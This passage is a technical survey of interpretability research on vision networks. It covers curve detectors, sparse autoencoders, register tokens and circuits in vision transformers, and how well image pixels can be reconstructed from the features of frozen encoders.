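In *Structuring Sparsity* (June 2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues question whether the separate curve detectors are the right description. An ordinary sparse autoencoder treats each feature as one direction that varies only in strength. But the angle of a curve varies continuously and returns to its start after a full turn, so it has no natural division into separate pieces. The researchers therefore grouped the dictionary's directions into blocks. Their method limits how many blocks are active at once but lets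 the activity within an active block take any value. The block's overall strength shows whether the feature is present, and the position within the block shows which version it is.

The first test of the block method used artificial data made by adding up points from known shapes such as circles and spheres. The method recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance of each shape's contribution. An ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53 per cent, because it broke the shapes into pieces.

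On InceptionV1, a single block of 16 dimensions stayed active for drawn curves at every angle. As the angle went through a full turn, the block's activity moved along a closed loop. Fel and colleagues split this loop into simple waves. The first repeats every 360° and accounts for 59 per cent of the variance, the second repeats every 180° and accounts for 18 per cent, and the third repeats every 120° and accounts for 12 per cent.

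Sharply tuned units can arise from such a smooth loop. Take an idealised version in which each of the three waves traces a circle, and a unit whose weights point towards the loop's position for its preferred angle. If a curve is turned away from that angle by δ, the unit's response is proportional to

0.59 cos δ + 0.18 cos 2δ + 0.12 cos 3δ

This is 0.89 at δ = 0. It falls to 68 per cent of that value at 30° and 10 per cent at 60°. At 90° it is negative, so rectification sets it to zero. A researcher who recorded only this unit would call it a curve detector for one angle. The second wave could also explain why some curve units in the third and fourth layers respond weakly to curves turned by 180°.

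The ten units are curve detectors by any ordinary test, and together they also encode the angle of a curve as a position on a ring, from which a later layer could read angles that no single unit prefers. The layer's signal is therefore more detailed than a list of detected shapes, though it still describes curves rather than the brightness of pixels. Fel and colleagues found that three waves capture 89 per cent of the variance, which is far from what a random baseline gives. This is stronger evidence than the split into waves itself, since a loop of any shape can be split that way. Their result covers only one family of features in one convolutional network.

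Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but they described this evidence as anecdotal, so it is only partly known how far the findings extend beyond InceptionV1. Curve detectors also appear in some models of the brain. ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain’s Visual Neurons Actually Work* reports on small networks that predict the responses of single neurons in V4, a region of the visual cortex where many neurons respond to the curvature of outlines. The early layers of these networks contained nearly the same filters for edges, curves and colour contrasts, whichever neuron they modelled. The networks diverged between the third and fourth layers, and each became a detector for dots, curves or textures, depending on the neuron. They predicted the neurons' responses better than the standard task-trained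 networks they were compared with, so the features learned from training on a task are not yet the best available description of these neurons.

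## What vision transformers represent, layer by layer

A vision transformer can combine distant parts of an image in its first layer, while InceptionV1 needs several layers to do so. But it also keeps one token for every patch through the last layer and changes each token by adding to it, so something close to the original patch could survive in the deepest layers.

### One patch token through a block

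A transformer is a stack of blocks with the same design but different weights. Each block applies attention and then a feed-forward network. ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks.

For attention, trained matrices turn each token i into three shorter vectors, a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The query of one token and the key of another determine how much the first token takes from the second:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

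The number of entries in a query is d. The weights αᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1, and the result for token i is the weighted average Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. Suppose an image has three patches with values 10, 50 and 50, for which qᵢ · kⱼ / √d is 2, 1 and 0. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the average is 23.4. Three patches that all had the value 23.4 would give the same result, so attention on its own does not preserve the individual patches. Each block runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and another matrix combines their outputs into one vector of the same length as the token.

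The feed-forward network, or MLP, processes each token separately. In ViT-B/16 it computes 3,072 weighted sums of the token's numbers, applies a smooth form of rectification and combines the results into a vector of the original length. It can detect combinations only of properties already in the token.

The residual connection adds each result to what was there before. If a is the output of attention and m the output of the MLP, a token leaves the twelfth block as

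x₁₂ = x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₁₂ + m₁₂

The first term, x₀, is the embedded patch plus its position code. If the 24 updates were small, or were in directions that the patch doesn't use, a late layer could read a near-copy of the patch from the token.

The design guarantees neither condition. In ViT-B/16, a patch can fill every dimension of its token, so none is reserved for the updates. An addition can also erase what it is added to, because a transformer, unlike the invertible networks of Jacobsen and colleagues, computes each update from the same token that it changes. For example, adding max(−x, 0) to x gives max(x, 0), which is rectification and turns both −3 and −5 into 0. Whether the patch survives therefore has to be measured.

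### Early comparisons with convolutional networks

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compares several vision transformers with ResNets, which are convolutional networks with residual connections. Most of the networks were trained on JFT-300M, a Google dataset of about 300 million images.

The team compared layers with a score called centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each layer, one makes a table of how similar the activity is for every pair of images, using dot products and subtracting averages. If K and L are the tables for two layers,

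CKA = (K · L) / √((K · K)(L · L))

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The score is 1 if the two tables are proportional to each other and 0 if they are unrelated. Rotating or rescaling a layer's activity leaves it unchanged.

CKA does not measure how much information survives. Suppose four images produce the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 in one layer and 2, −1, −4 and 3 in another. The CKA is 0, although each value in the first layer corresponds to exactly one value in the second. The score can also be high when information has been lost, because the directions with the most variation dominate the tables and fine detail contributes little.

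By this measure, early and late layers were much more alike in the transformers than in the ResNets. The lower half of the ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer, so the transformer reached similar activity in fewer layers. The last third of the transformer did not closely resemble any part of the ResNet.

Attention explains part of the difference. For each head, Raghu and colleagues averaged the distance between a patch and the patches it attended to, weighted by αᵢⱼ, over 5,000 images. In the lowest layers, some heads attended to nearby patches and others to patches across the image, while in the highest layers every head attended widely. The output of the most local heads was the most similar to early ResNet layers, and the similarity fell steadily as heads with longer distances were included. Large transformers trained only on ImageNet did not develop local heads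 in their early layers, and they classified much less accurately. Convolutional networks have local filtering built in, but transformers have to learn it, which took far more than a million images in these experiments.

The same work measured the residual route in a ViT-B/16 by dividing the length of the token vector that bypasses each update by the length of the update. For patch tokens, this ratio was fairly low in the first half of the network and high in the second, so the first half changes the tokens considerably and the second half mostly passes on the result. By the end, the residual connection carries something closer to the token halfway through the network than to the original patch.

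A token can change a lot overall even if the ratio is high at every step. If each of the 24 updates is a quarter as long as the token it joins and at right angles to it, each multiplies the token's squared length by 17/16. After all 24, the squared length is 4.3 times its original value, and the original patch accounts for 23 per cent of it.

To test the role of the residual connections directly, the team trained transformers without them in one block. The layers before that block had little similarity to the layers after it, and removing the connections from a middle block lowered performance by 4 per cent.

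In the transformer's final block, patch tokens from the interior of the image were also still most similar (by CKA across images) to the input patches at their own locations, whereas a ResNet's final features matched a broad area about equally well. This is partly because the transformer's classifier used only the class token, so the loss didn't require the final patch tokens to describe the whole image. When the team trained a transformer to classify from the average of all its patch tokens, the tokens became less local, and a single token could be used to identify the object about as accurately as all of them together.

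### Tokens that lose their patch

A more direct test is to read the pixels from a token with a linear probe. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues did this in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) while looking for the cause of a defect in DINOv2. An algorithm that finds objects by comparing patch tokens worked well with the original DINO but poorly with DINOv2.

The cause was about 2 per cent of the patch tokens, whose vectors were roughly ten times as long as the others. In a DINOv2 model with 40 layers, these outliers emerged around layer 15, and only after a third of training. Of six model sizes, only the three largest had them. They mostly appeared at patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background.

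| What a linear probe reads from one token | Ordinary patch token | Outlier patch token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, per cent correct | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| Average distance from the true position | 0.79 | 5.09 | – |
| Error in the patch's pixels | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| Type of aircraft, per cent correct | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| ImageNet class, per cent correct | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |

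The outlier tokens had lost much of the information about their own patches but contained a good summary of the image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image. The residual connection didn't prevent the network from overwriting the patch information in these tokens. Little information about the image may be lost, though, since neighbouring tokens contain nearly the same pixel information.

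The probe's error for ordinary tokens, 18.38, is lower than 25.23, but without a baseline, such as the error of always guessing the average patch, we can't tell what share of the pixel detail is linearly readable.

To fix this, the team added a few extra tokens that belong to no patch and that the network can use for storage. They called these tokens registers and discarded them at the output. The outliers disappeared from the patch tokens in DINOv2, in a classifier trained on labels and in an image-text model. On one set of photographs, the object-finding algorithm's success rate rose from 35.3 to 55.4 per cent with DINOv2 but fell slightly with the image-text model, from 38.8 to 37.1 per cent.

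The registers took over the outliers' function. In one comparison, a probe classified aircraft types with 73.3 per cent accuracy from an outlier and 71.1 per cent from the register that replaced it. The ordinary patch tokens hardly changed, with pixel errors of 15.9 without registers and 16.0 with them.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) removes the outliers without retraining. It traces them to particular neurons and edits the activity of those neurons in the trained network. How common outliers are across designs depends on the definition. Darcet's team used a fixed cut-off for token length in a model whose tokens fell into two clear groups by length. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead counts the longest 2 per cent of tokens in each model as outliers, so every model has the same share, even one without a separate group of long tokens.

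### Features from the first layer to the last

Unlike probes, which test for properties chosen in advance, sparse autoencoders can reveal properties that nobody thought to test for. Gorton used them to find missing curve detectors in InceptionV1. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies them to the tokens after every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a transformer trained on labels. The autoencoders explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. The researchers then examined 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total.

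Features in the early layers of the label-trained transformer mostly respond to patterns inside a single patch, such as colours and lines. One first-layer feature detects an L-shaped corner when it fits within one patch, but not when it falls across several. A convolutional filter that moves in small steps does not have this limitation.

Curve detectors appear as early as the second layer. Each responds to drawn curves at one angle, and together they cover all angles, as in InceptionV1. Other early features respond to a particular row, column or patch regardless of what the picture shows, because the network adds a position code to every token. In deeper layers, the position features cover broader areas.

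Features for parts of objects, such as one for the foreheads of various animals, emerge in the middle layers. These layers also contain features that people find hard to name, including some for vanishing points and for the narrow space between two objects. In a blind test, the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated features easier to interpret than single units in every layer, but the ratings were lower in the middle layers than in the early or late ones. Features for whole objects become more common in the late layers.

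Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, studied the output of a medium-sized DINOv2 model in more detail. For each image, the model produces 256 patch tokens, four registers and a class token. They trained a dictionary of 32,000 items, which they call concepts, and represented each token with at most eight of them. This captured more than 88 per cent of the variance in the tokens. To see which concepts matter for a task, they calculated how much each one contributes to the output of a linear probe for that task.

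The 50 concepts that contribute most to dividing an image into objects all follow contours, such as the outline of an animal's ears or the side of a tower. The last layer is therefore still sensitive to edges, but as the borders of objects. The dictionary also has concepts for horizontal and vertical lines, though the paper describes no family of curve detectors. For estimating depth, the most useful concepts respond to converging lines, to shading or to changes between fine and coarse texture. The team identified these three groups by altering the pictures, for example smoothing away shadows, and measuring how the concepts' responses changed.

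Some of the concepts most important for naming objects are active everywhere except on the object. One such concept, for rabbits, is active on the patches around the rabbit and disappears from them when the rabbit is masked out. The final token of a background patch contains information that isn't in the patch's pixels, so it can't be just a copy of the patch.

Position fades as this information accumulates. Linear probes recovered a token's exact grid position almost perfectly up to layer 8 of 12, then their accuracy collapsed. By the last layers, only a smooth two-dimensional signal for left–right and up–down remained. This agrees with the table above, where the exact position could be recovered from ordinary output tokens less than half the time, but the average error was less than one patch.

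Fel and colleagues recorded where each concept was active across 1.4 million images and found hundreds that were active only in registers, compared with one that was active only in the class token. The register-only concepts relate to properties of the whole picture, such as illumination, motion blur, reflections, lens distortion and artistic style. The team measured where concepts were active but inferred their meanings from example images, without controlled changes like those they made for depth, so the meanings are less certain.

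Registers can represent blur and lighting and still be useful for identifying aircraft, because they can also contain concepts they share with other tokens, which an analysis of exclusive concepts leaves out. Darcet's team found no outliers in models of this size, so registers seem to collect information about the whole image even in networks that were not overwriting patches to store it.

### How well simplified models reproduce the original

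A list of features does not explain how the network uses them. The residual replacement model treats features in successive layers as the nodes of a graph and estimates how much each one influences features in the next layer. It works backward from the output and keeps only the most influential features. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, these features respond to green in the first six layers, then to round shapes, then to round fruit. A feature specific to Granny Smiths appears near the end, and the residual connections carry it to the output.

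The same method can start from a single feature. For a detector of upper-half curves, it finds colour contrasts that feed a line detector, which feeds a simpler curve detector. That simpler detector and other line detectors then feed the upper-half curve detector. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in much the same order, although it has no attention.

To test such a circuit, the researchers replaced everything outside it with typical values and measured

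faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole network) − m(nothing))

where m is the network's score for the correct class relative to its average score for all classes. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, faithfulness was 94.1 per cent for the label-trained transformer, 85.1 for DINOv2 and 82.3 for CLIP. Randomly chosen features gave 27 to 30 per cent, and the best circuits made of single units gave 61.4, 42.8 and 32.4. The circuits thus account for most of the evidence for one class, but that requires far less than the whole picture. They also average each feature over all tokens, which removes its location.

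Cross-layer transcoders aim at a stricter standard, which is to replace parts of the network and leave it working. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained them on two CLIP transformers. At each layer i, the method turns the input of the MLP into a sparse list of features zᵢ. It then predicts the output of the MLP in layer j from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

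ŷⱼ = z₁W₁ⱼ + z₂W₂ⱼ + … + zⱼWⱼⱼ

The predictions captured about 85 to 95 per cent of the variance, depending on the model, the images and the type of sparsity. With one version, which allows 128 active features per token, the CLIP model with 32-by-32-pixel patches named objects from 100 ImageNet classes as follows.

| MLPs replaced | Accuracy, class token only | Accuracy, all tokens |
|---|---|---|
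| none | 80.42 | 80.42 |
| last 2 | 80.72 | 80.58 |
| last 5 | 80.72 | 80.44 |
| last 9 | 80.78 | 75.36 |
| all 12 | 80.86 | 68.90 |

Replacing the late MLPs does not lower accuracy, but errors in the early patch tokens build up through the network. In this example, accuracy fell by 11.5 points even though the predictions captured 90 per cent of the variance on average, so the missing 10 per cent evidently contains information the network uses. The 88 per cent for the DINOv2 dictionary may likewise leave out important information, including fine pixel detail. Smaller patches reduced the loss in accuracy. In the model with 16-by-16-pixel patches, replacing all the MLPs for all tokens lowered accuracy only from 84.34 to 80.94 per cent.

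The terms of the sum also show which layers contribute to each prediction. For patch tokens, most of the prediction comes from features in the same layer, but first-layer features contribute something at every depth. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that edges and textures may persist into the deeper layers. This is a conjecture, because they did not identify what the first-layer features respond to. The method shows that earlier features help to predict a late MLP's output, but not whether the MLP uses them directly.

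Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, studied connections instead of features. They removed connections between a transformer's attention heads and MLPs one at a time, as long as the network still recognised a given class. To remove a connection, they replaced its activity with the activity caused by a second version of the photograph, in which software had erased the object and filled in the background. In a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, fewer than 10 per cent of the connections were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the chosen class. The removed connections still carried information about the background, so the result concerns only the route that information about the object takes.

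The method does not reveal what the connections carry, and the paper reports no edge or curve features. It offers causal evidence that some routes are specific. When someone writes a misleading word across a photograph, an image-text model often names the word instead of the object. The team suppressed activity along the connections responsible, which reduced the success rate of such attacks from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent. Suppressing random circuits of the same size had no such effect. But when the team used different photographs, the circuits for the same class shared only 60 to 80 per cent of their combined connections. Żukowska and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the network, which would mean that no single circuit is the correct one.

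### Features that a dictionary may impose

A sparse autoencoder can split a continuous property into separate features, as it did with the angles of curves in InceptionV1. The number of features depends on how many may be active at once. Suppose tokens vary smoothly from (1, 0) to (0, 1). If two features may be active at once, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough to reconstruct every token exactly. If only one may be active, the reconstruction of the middle token, (0.5, 0.5), loses half of its squared length. Training would then add a feature for the middle, and more between the middle and the ends. A researcher would count two features in the first case and perhaps dozens in the second, although the network is the same.

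Ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to find different features each time they are trained. Fel and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring every feature in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real tokens, or close to one. That makes the results repeatable, but the way the representation is divided into features can still be arbitrary.

Their own checks count against the assumptions behind the dictionary. Its items should be nearly at right angles to each other, but many are more closely aligned than random vectors would be. Three items, which encode position, are active across the whole dataset, although the method assumes that each feature is rare. Some items form opposite pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts. The method itself can produce such pairs because it does not allow negative amounts. A property that varies in both directions therefore needs two items, like the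 retina's ON and OFF cells, even though the network may represent it on a single scale.

The paper proposes a different description, based on how attention works. Each head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and the block adds up the heads' outputs. A token might therefore be a sum of several mixtures, for example one that places it near "rabbit" among animals and another that places it near "brown" among colours. In a first test, mixtures of only ten landmarks per image reproduced the tokens as well as the sparse dictionary did. However, the landmarks were fitted to each image separately, while the dictionary is shared across all images. The researchers describe the result as compatible with their proposal but not proof of it.

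The objection is weaker where an experiment tests a feature independently of the dictionary. Nothing in a sparse autoencoder favours curves or angles, yet drawn curves produced orderly responses. The residual replacement study also removed features that had misled the label-trained classifier, such as graffiti, which it had used as evidence for freight cars. Across seven classes, its score for distinguishing real examples from pictures with only the misleading feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904 (1 is perfect), while overall accuracy fell by 0.1 points. The network therefore uses the directions the dictionary found. These experiments do not show whether it represents graffiti as one feature or as a region in a continuous range of surface patterns.

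## Reconstructing the image from a network's features

Linear probes and sparse dictionaries show which properties are easy to read from a layer's activity. Researchers try to reconstruct the entire image from that activity to find out how much of it survives. One method, feature inversion, searches for an image that produces the same activity. The other trains a decoder on many images to turn activity back into pixels.

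### Searching for an image that matches

In 2014 Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi applied feature inversion to a convolutional network similar to AlexNet. Let h be the activity that a layer produced for some photograph, and f(x) the activity it produces for a candidate image x. The search looks for

x* = argminₓ [‖f(x) − h‖² + λR(x)]

The first term measures the mismatch between the two sets of activity. R(x) penalises images that don't look natural, for example because neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search works like activation maximisation, but targets the activity of an entire layer instead of one unit. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that several layers retain photographically accurate information, but that deeper layers constrain the exact position and appearance of things less.

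An image can match the original's features exactly and still have different pixels. If a layer outputs only the first pixel and the rises in brightness, it gives the same output for the original row 10, 10, 50, 50, 10, 10 and for the row 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, 50, so the first term is zero for both. If R adds up the differences between neighbours (ignoring signs), it is 80 for the original and 40 for the other row, so the search returns the other row. The result of an inversion therefore has to be compared with the original image. A poor result is also ambiguous, because the layer may have lost the information or the search may have stopped at a bad solution.

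### Recovery from damaged features

In *Readout Representation*, Onoo and colleagues tested how much noise a layer's activity can take before inversion fails. They recorded the activity that 64 ImageNet photographs produced in several layers of VGG19 (a convolutional classifier), DINOv2 and CLIP. They then added random noise at ten strengths and inverted the noisy activity. They measured both the damage to the activity and the success of the inversion by correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation, so a perfect match scores 0.

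In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, the recovered image stayed within a distance of 0.1 from the original even when noise moved the features by 0.7. A distance of 0.7 means a correlation of 0.3, which requires noise with about ten times the variance of the features. The lower and middle layers of DINOv2 behaved similarly, but in CLIP only the lower layers did.

Redundancy helps explain this tolerance. Suppose four units each store a pixel value of 40, and noise turns them into 60, 30, 25 and 45. Their average, 40, is the single value with the smallest total squared error. Inversion does something similar on a larger scale, because it is restricted to activity that an image could produce. One of the VGG19 layers in the experiment outputs 56 × 56 × 256 = 802,816 numbers for an image 224 pixels wide, more than five for every colour value in the image.

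The experiment also uses no learned model of what photographs look like. To keep the images free of speckle, the researchers generated each one with an untrained convolutional network, whose structure favours smooth images, and adjusted that network's weights during the search. Inverting the features without this network led to the same conclusions.

However, a correlation of 0.9 is a lenient criterion for success, since decoders of ganglion-cell spikes reached about this score while missing most of the fine detail. The results show that early and middle layers store the main structure of an image very robustly, but they are weaker evidence about fine texture.

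### Training a decoder

In 2015 Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox trained convolutional networks to perform the inversion in a single pass. Their decoder D learned from many photographs to minimise the average of

‖x − D(f(x))‖²

The best guess under this loss is again an average of the possible images, so the result is sharp where the features determine the image and blurred elsewhere. Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered the colours and rough contours of photographs from the higher layers of AlexNet, and even from its final output, the probabilities of the 1,000 classes.

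A decoder can use regularities in its training data that an inversion with a simple penalty lacks. If the decoder was trained only on rows with bars two pixels wide, it correctly restores 10, 10, 50, 50, 10, 10 from the first pixel and the rises, but it wrongly produces the same row for 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, 50. An accurate reconstruction can therefore contain details of a picture that are missing from the features.

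### Reconstruction from frozen encoders

Zheng and colleagues trained decoders for several modern encoders in October 2025, as a step towards better image generators. They call the combination of a frozen encoder and a trained decoder a representation autoencoder. The encoder turns an image of 256 by 256 pixels into 256 patch tokens, and a transformer turns each token back into a square of pixels. With x̂ for the reconstruction, the decoder's loss is

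L = L1(x̂, x) + ω₁ · LPIPS(x̂, x) + ω₂ · GAN(x̂)

L1 is the average absolute pixel error, LPIPS is the learned image distance, GAN is an adversarial loss, and the constants ω₁ and ω₂ weight the terms. The adversarial loss comes from a second network that learns to distinguish reconstructions from real photographs, and it is low when that network can't distinguish them. This loss rewards realistic texture whether or not it matches the original.

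| Encoder | Training task | rFID (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| MAE-B | fill in missing patches | 0.16 |
| DINOv2-B | self-distillation | 0.49 |
| SigLIP2-B | match images with captions | 0.53 |
| SD-VAE | reconstruct the image | 0.62 |

All three frozen encoders scored better than SD-VAE. Zheng and colleagues took this as evidence against the common belief that encoders trained for recognition discard low-level detail.

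MAE-B's score is the lowest, but it is the weakest evidence for that conclusion because the model's loss rewarded pixel detail. DINOv2 and SigLIP2 are better tests because their losses did not. The difference between their scores is too small to mean much. Replacing the largest decoder for DINOv2-B with a smaller one raised its rFID from 0.49 to 0.58, an increase more than twice the gap between the two encoders.

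The size of the encoder hardly affected rFID, which was 0.52, 0.49 and 0.52 for the small, medium and large versions of DINOv2. For each image, the small version outputs 256 × 384 = 98,304 numbers, half as many as the image contains. A measure of how completely pixel information is preserved would probably change more with such a difference than rFID does.

### The last layer and the layers before it

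Zheng and colleagues decoded only the encoder's last layer. In May 2026, Singh and colleagues generalised the method by adding up the tokens of the last K layers:

x = z₂₄ + z₂₃ + … + z₂₅₋ₖ

The team used DINOv3-L, a self-distilled transformer with 24 layers. The sum of K layers' features has as many numbers per patch as one layer, so the decoder's input is the same size whatever K is. The last layer alone gave a PSNR of 18.93 dB and an rFID of 0.60. Both scores improved steadily as the team added layers, reaching 27.03 dB and 0.18 with 23 layers.

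PSNR converts into a typical pixel error of 255 × 10^(−PSNR/20) grey levels:

- last layer: 255 × 10^(−18.93/20) ≈ 29
- sum of 23 layers: 255 × 10^(−27.03/20) ≈ 11

The squared error is about 6.5 times larger from the last layer than from the sum. Colour values in ImageNet have a standard deviation of roughly 57 grey levels, so a decoder that always output the average colour would typically be off by about that much. By this rough standard, a reconstruction from the last layer leaves a quarter of the variation in pixel values unexplained, and one from the sum leaves about 4 per cent.

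Pixel detail therefore becomes much harder to recover towards the end of the network. The size of the last layer does not explain this, since its 256 tokens of 1,024 numbers hold a third more values than the image. The improvement also does not depend on adding layers in a special way. When the team instead joined the layers end to end and compressed them with a fixed random matrix, the rFID for eight layers was nearly the same, at 0.268 instead of 0.264.

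The last layer may still contain more detail than its score indicates. Singh and colleagues added noise to the features during training to prepare their decoders for imperfect generated images, and a decoder trained on noisy features learns to ignore detail that the features encode only faintly. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained without such noise and obtained 20.30 dB from the last layer of the smaller DINOv3-B. This is slightly better than the 18.93 dB obtained with noise but still far below the 27.03 dB from the sum, so the noise probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

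### Whether the features lack colour and texture

A few months after Zheng and colleagues published their results, Liu, Qin and colleagues described the same kind of encoder in nearly opposite terms. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (February 2026) states that the features of such encoders often lack low-level information such as colour and texture, which degrades reconstructions.

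Most of the disagreement comes from the scores. In the table below, SD-VAE's PSNR comes from Liu and colleagues and its rFID from Zheng and colleagues. The scores for DINOv2-B and DINOv3-B come from Drexlin and colleagues, and those for DINOv3-L from Singh and colleagues. Each group trained its own decoders, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Features | PSNR, dB | Typical pixel error, grey levels | rFID |
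|---|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE | 25.65 | 13 | 0.62 |
| DINOv2-B, last layer | 19.49 | 27 | 0.52 |
| DINOv3-B, last layer | 20.30 | 25 | 0.47 |
| DINOv3-L, last layer | 18.93 | 29 | 0.60 |
| DINOv3-L, sum of 23 layers | 27.03 | 11 | 0.18 |

SD-VAE has the worst rFID in the table, but its PSNR is 5 to 7 dB higher than that of any last layer, which means its pixel errors are about half as large. As a set, reconstructions from a frozen encoder's last layer therefore look like photographs, but each one differs considerably from the photograph the encoder received. Zheng and colleagues' rFID scores don't show that the last layer preserves the details of each picture.

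The rest of the disagreement comes from the choice of layer. The sum of 23 layers scores better than SD-VAE on both measures, so a frozen encoder contains detailed information about colour and texture. Liu and colleagues are right that much of this information is missing from the encoder's final features or very hard to extract from them.

Liu and colleagues restored the detail with a system called LV-RAE. A second encoder, only six layers deep, receives both the image and the frozen features u. It outputs a correction r, and the decoder works from

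z = LayerNorm(r + u)

where LayerNorm rescales each token to a standard range. The training loss penalises both the reconstruction error and the distance between z and u, so the correction has to stay small. With DINOv3-B as the frozen encoder, the system reached 32.50 dB on ImageNet, a typical error of 6 grey levels. That is about 12 dB more than Drexlin and colleagues obtained from the uncorrected features of the same model. A difference of this size is unlikely to come from the decoders alone.

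Yet the corrected features scored 0.987 for similarity to the frozen ones, where 1 means identical. This common measure of similarity is a variant of CKA based on whether images keep the same nearest neighbours. Two sets of features can thus score as nearly identical on such measures and still differ greatly in how much information about the image they contain.

Detail stored in such small changes is also easy to destroy. On photographs from the COCO collection, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowered LV-RAE's PSNR from 32.32 to 17.72 dB. In Onoo's inversions, the features of VGG19's middle layers tolerated far stronger noise, but the score was more lenient.

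The experiments also suggest that encoders differ in how much detail they retain. On COCO, LV-RAE scored 32.32 dB with DINOv3-B, 29.30 with DINOv2-B and 27.66 with SigLIP2. The order was the same when Liu and colleagues instead retrained the encoders to improve reconstruction, and they conclude that DINOv3 starts with richer low-level information. This evidence is indirect, because in both experiments the system could add information to the features, but it agrees with Drexlin's scores for the frozen DINOv2 and DINOv3 models.

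### Which layers supply the detail

The gain from adding up layers does not show which layers the detail comes from. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (September 2026) tested this in DINOv3-L by averaging the features of 23 layers, which is equivalent to Singh's sum except in scale, and then leaving out one layer at a time. Leaving out a single shallow layer reduced an ordinary decoder's reconstruction quality by up to 3 dB.

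Most of that loss came from the ordinary decoder, which had been trained only on the exact average of all 23 layers. When the team trained a second decoder on averages of randomly selected layers, the same omissions caused a loss of less than 0.5 dB. The remaining layers contained most of the missing information, but the ordinary decoder couldn't use it.

The PSNRs of three decoders on the same three inputs show how strongly a score depends on the decoder. The seven layers are the odd-numbered layers from 11 to 23.

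| Training input of the decoder | PSNR from all 23 layers | PSNR from seven layers | PSNR from layer 11 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 23 layers | 27.04 | 12.51 | 14.31 |
| the seven layers | 18.37 | 22.58 | 17.50 |
| random selections | 27.52 | 23.77 | 25.13 |

The first decoder reconstructs the picture from layer 11 with a typical error of 49 grey levels, which on its own would suggest that the layer has lost most of the picture. The third decoder recovers the picture from the same numbers with an error of 14. We can't rank layers by how much information they contain using scores from different decoders, or from one decoder on inputs unlike its training data.

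To divide the credit among the layers more fairly, the team calculated each layer's Shapley value, which is the average change in PSNR when that layer is added to the ones already selected, over many random orders. As an invented example, suppose the decoder scores 10 dB without any features, 24 with a shallow layer, 19 with a deep one and 27 with both. The shallow layer adds 14 dB if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its value is 11. The deep layer adds 9 or 3, so its value is 6. In DINOv3-L, the five shallowest layers had the highest values with both the ordinary decoder and the one trained on random selections of layers.

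This result is fairly reliable because two decoders with such different weaknesses agree on it. The table supports it too. Layer 11 alone gave 25.13 dB from a decoder that had to work for every layer, whereas a decoder built for the last layer reached only 18.93 dB in Singh's experiments. With the third decoder, layer 11 alone scored higher than its average with six deeper layers. Averaging reduces layer 11's share of the decoder's input to a seventh, and the deeper layers evidently didn't make up for that reduction.

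On all 23 layers, the third decoder had a slightly better PSNR than the first but a worse rFID (0.42 compared with 0.18). A version that left out only 5 per cent of the layers during training reached a PSNR of 28.59 dB.

### What the registers add

Most representation autoencoders decode the patch tokens and discard the registers. Fel and colleagues found that some features active only in registers relate to lighting, blur and style, so discarding the registers may lose useful information. In October 2026, Drexlin and colleagues tested this on versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3 with four registers.

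In one experiment, the decoder received only the four registers of DINOv2, which contain 4 × 768 = 3,072 numbers, one sixty-fourth as many as the image. The reconstructions show some of the original colours and textures, such as those of grass or clouds, but objects and their layout are largely missing. The evidence is a set of example pictures, some of which the team chose after inspecting the results, so it shows what registers can contain but not how reliably they contain it.

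The main experiment measured what registers add when the decoder already has every patch token. The team trained three decoders for each condition and tested them on 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Encoder | Decoder input | PSNR, dB | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B | patches | 19.49 | 0.521 |
| DINOv2-B | patches and registers | 19.73 | 0.472 |
| DINOv3-B | patches | 20.30 | 0.467 |
| DINOv3-B | patches and registers | 20.54 | 0.442 |

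Registers consistently reduced the mean squared error, but only by about 3 per cent, so they don't contain most of the pixel detail that the final patch tokens lack.

To see what kind of error the registers corrected, the team split it into two parts. If μ(x) is the average colour of image x,

MSE(x, x̂) = ⅓‖μ(x) − μ(x̂)‖² + MSE(x − μ(x), x̂ − μ(x̂))

The first part is the error in the picture's overall colour, and the second is the error in how colours vary within it. On a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, registers lowered the total error by 8.5 per cent. Of that reduction, 43 per cent came from the first part and 57 per cent from the second. The second part fell by 5.3 per cent on average, though it rose for about a fifth of the reconstructions.

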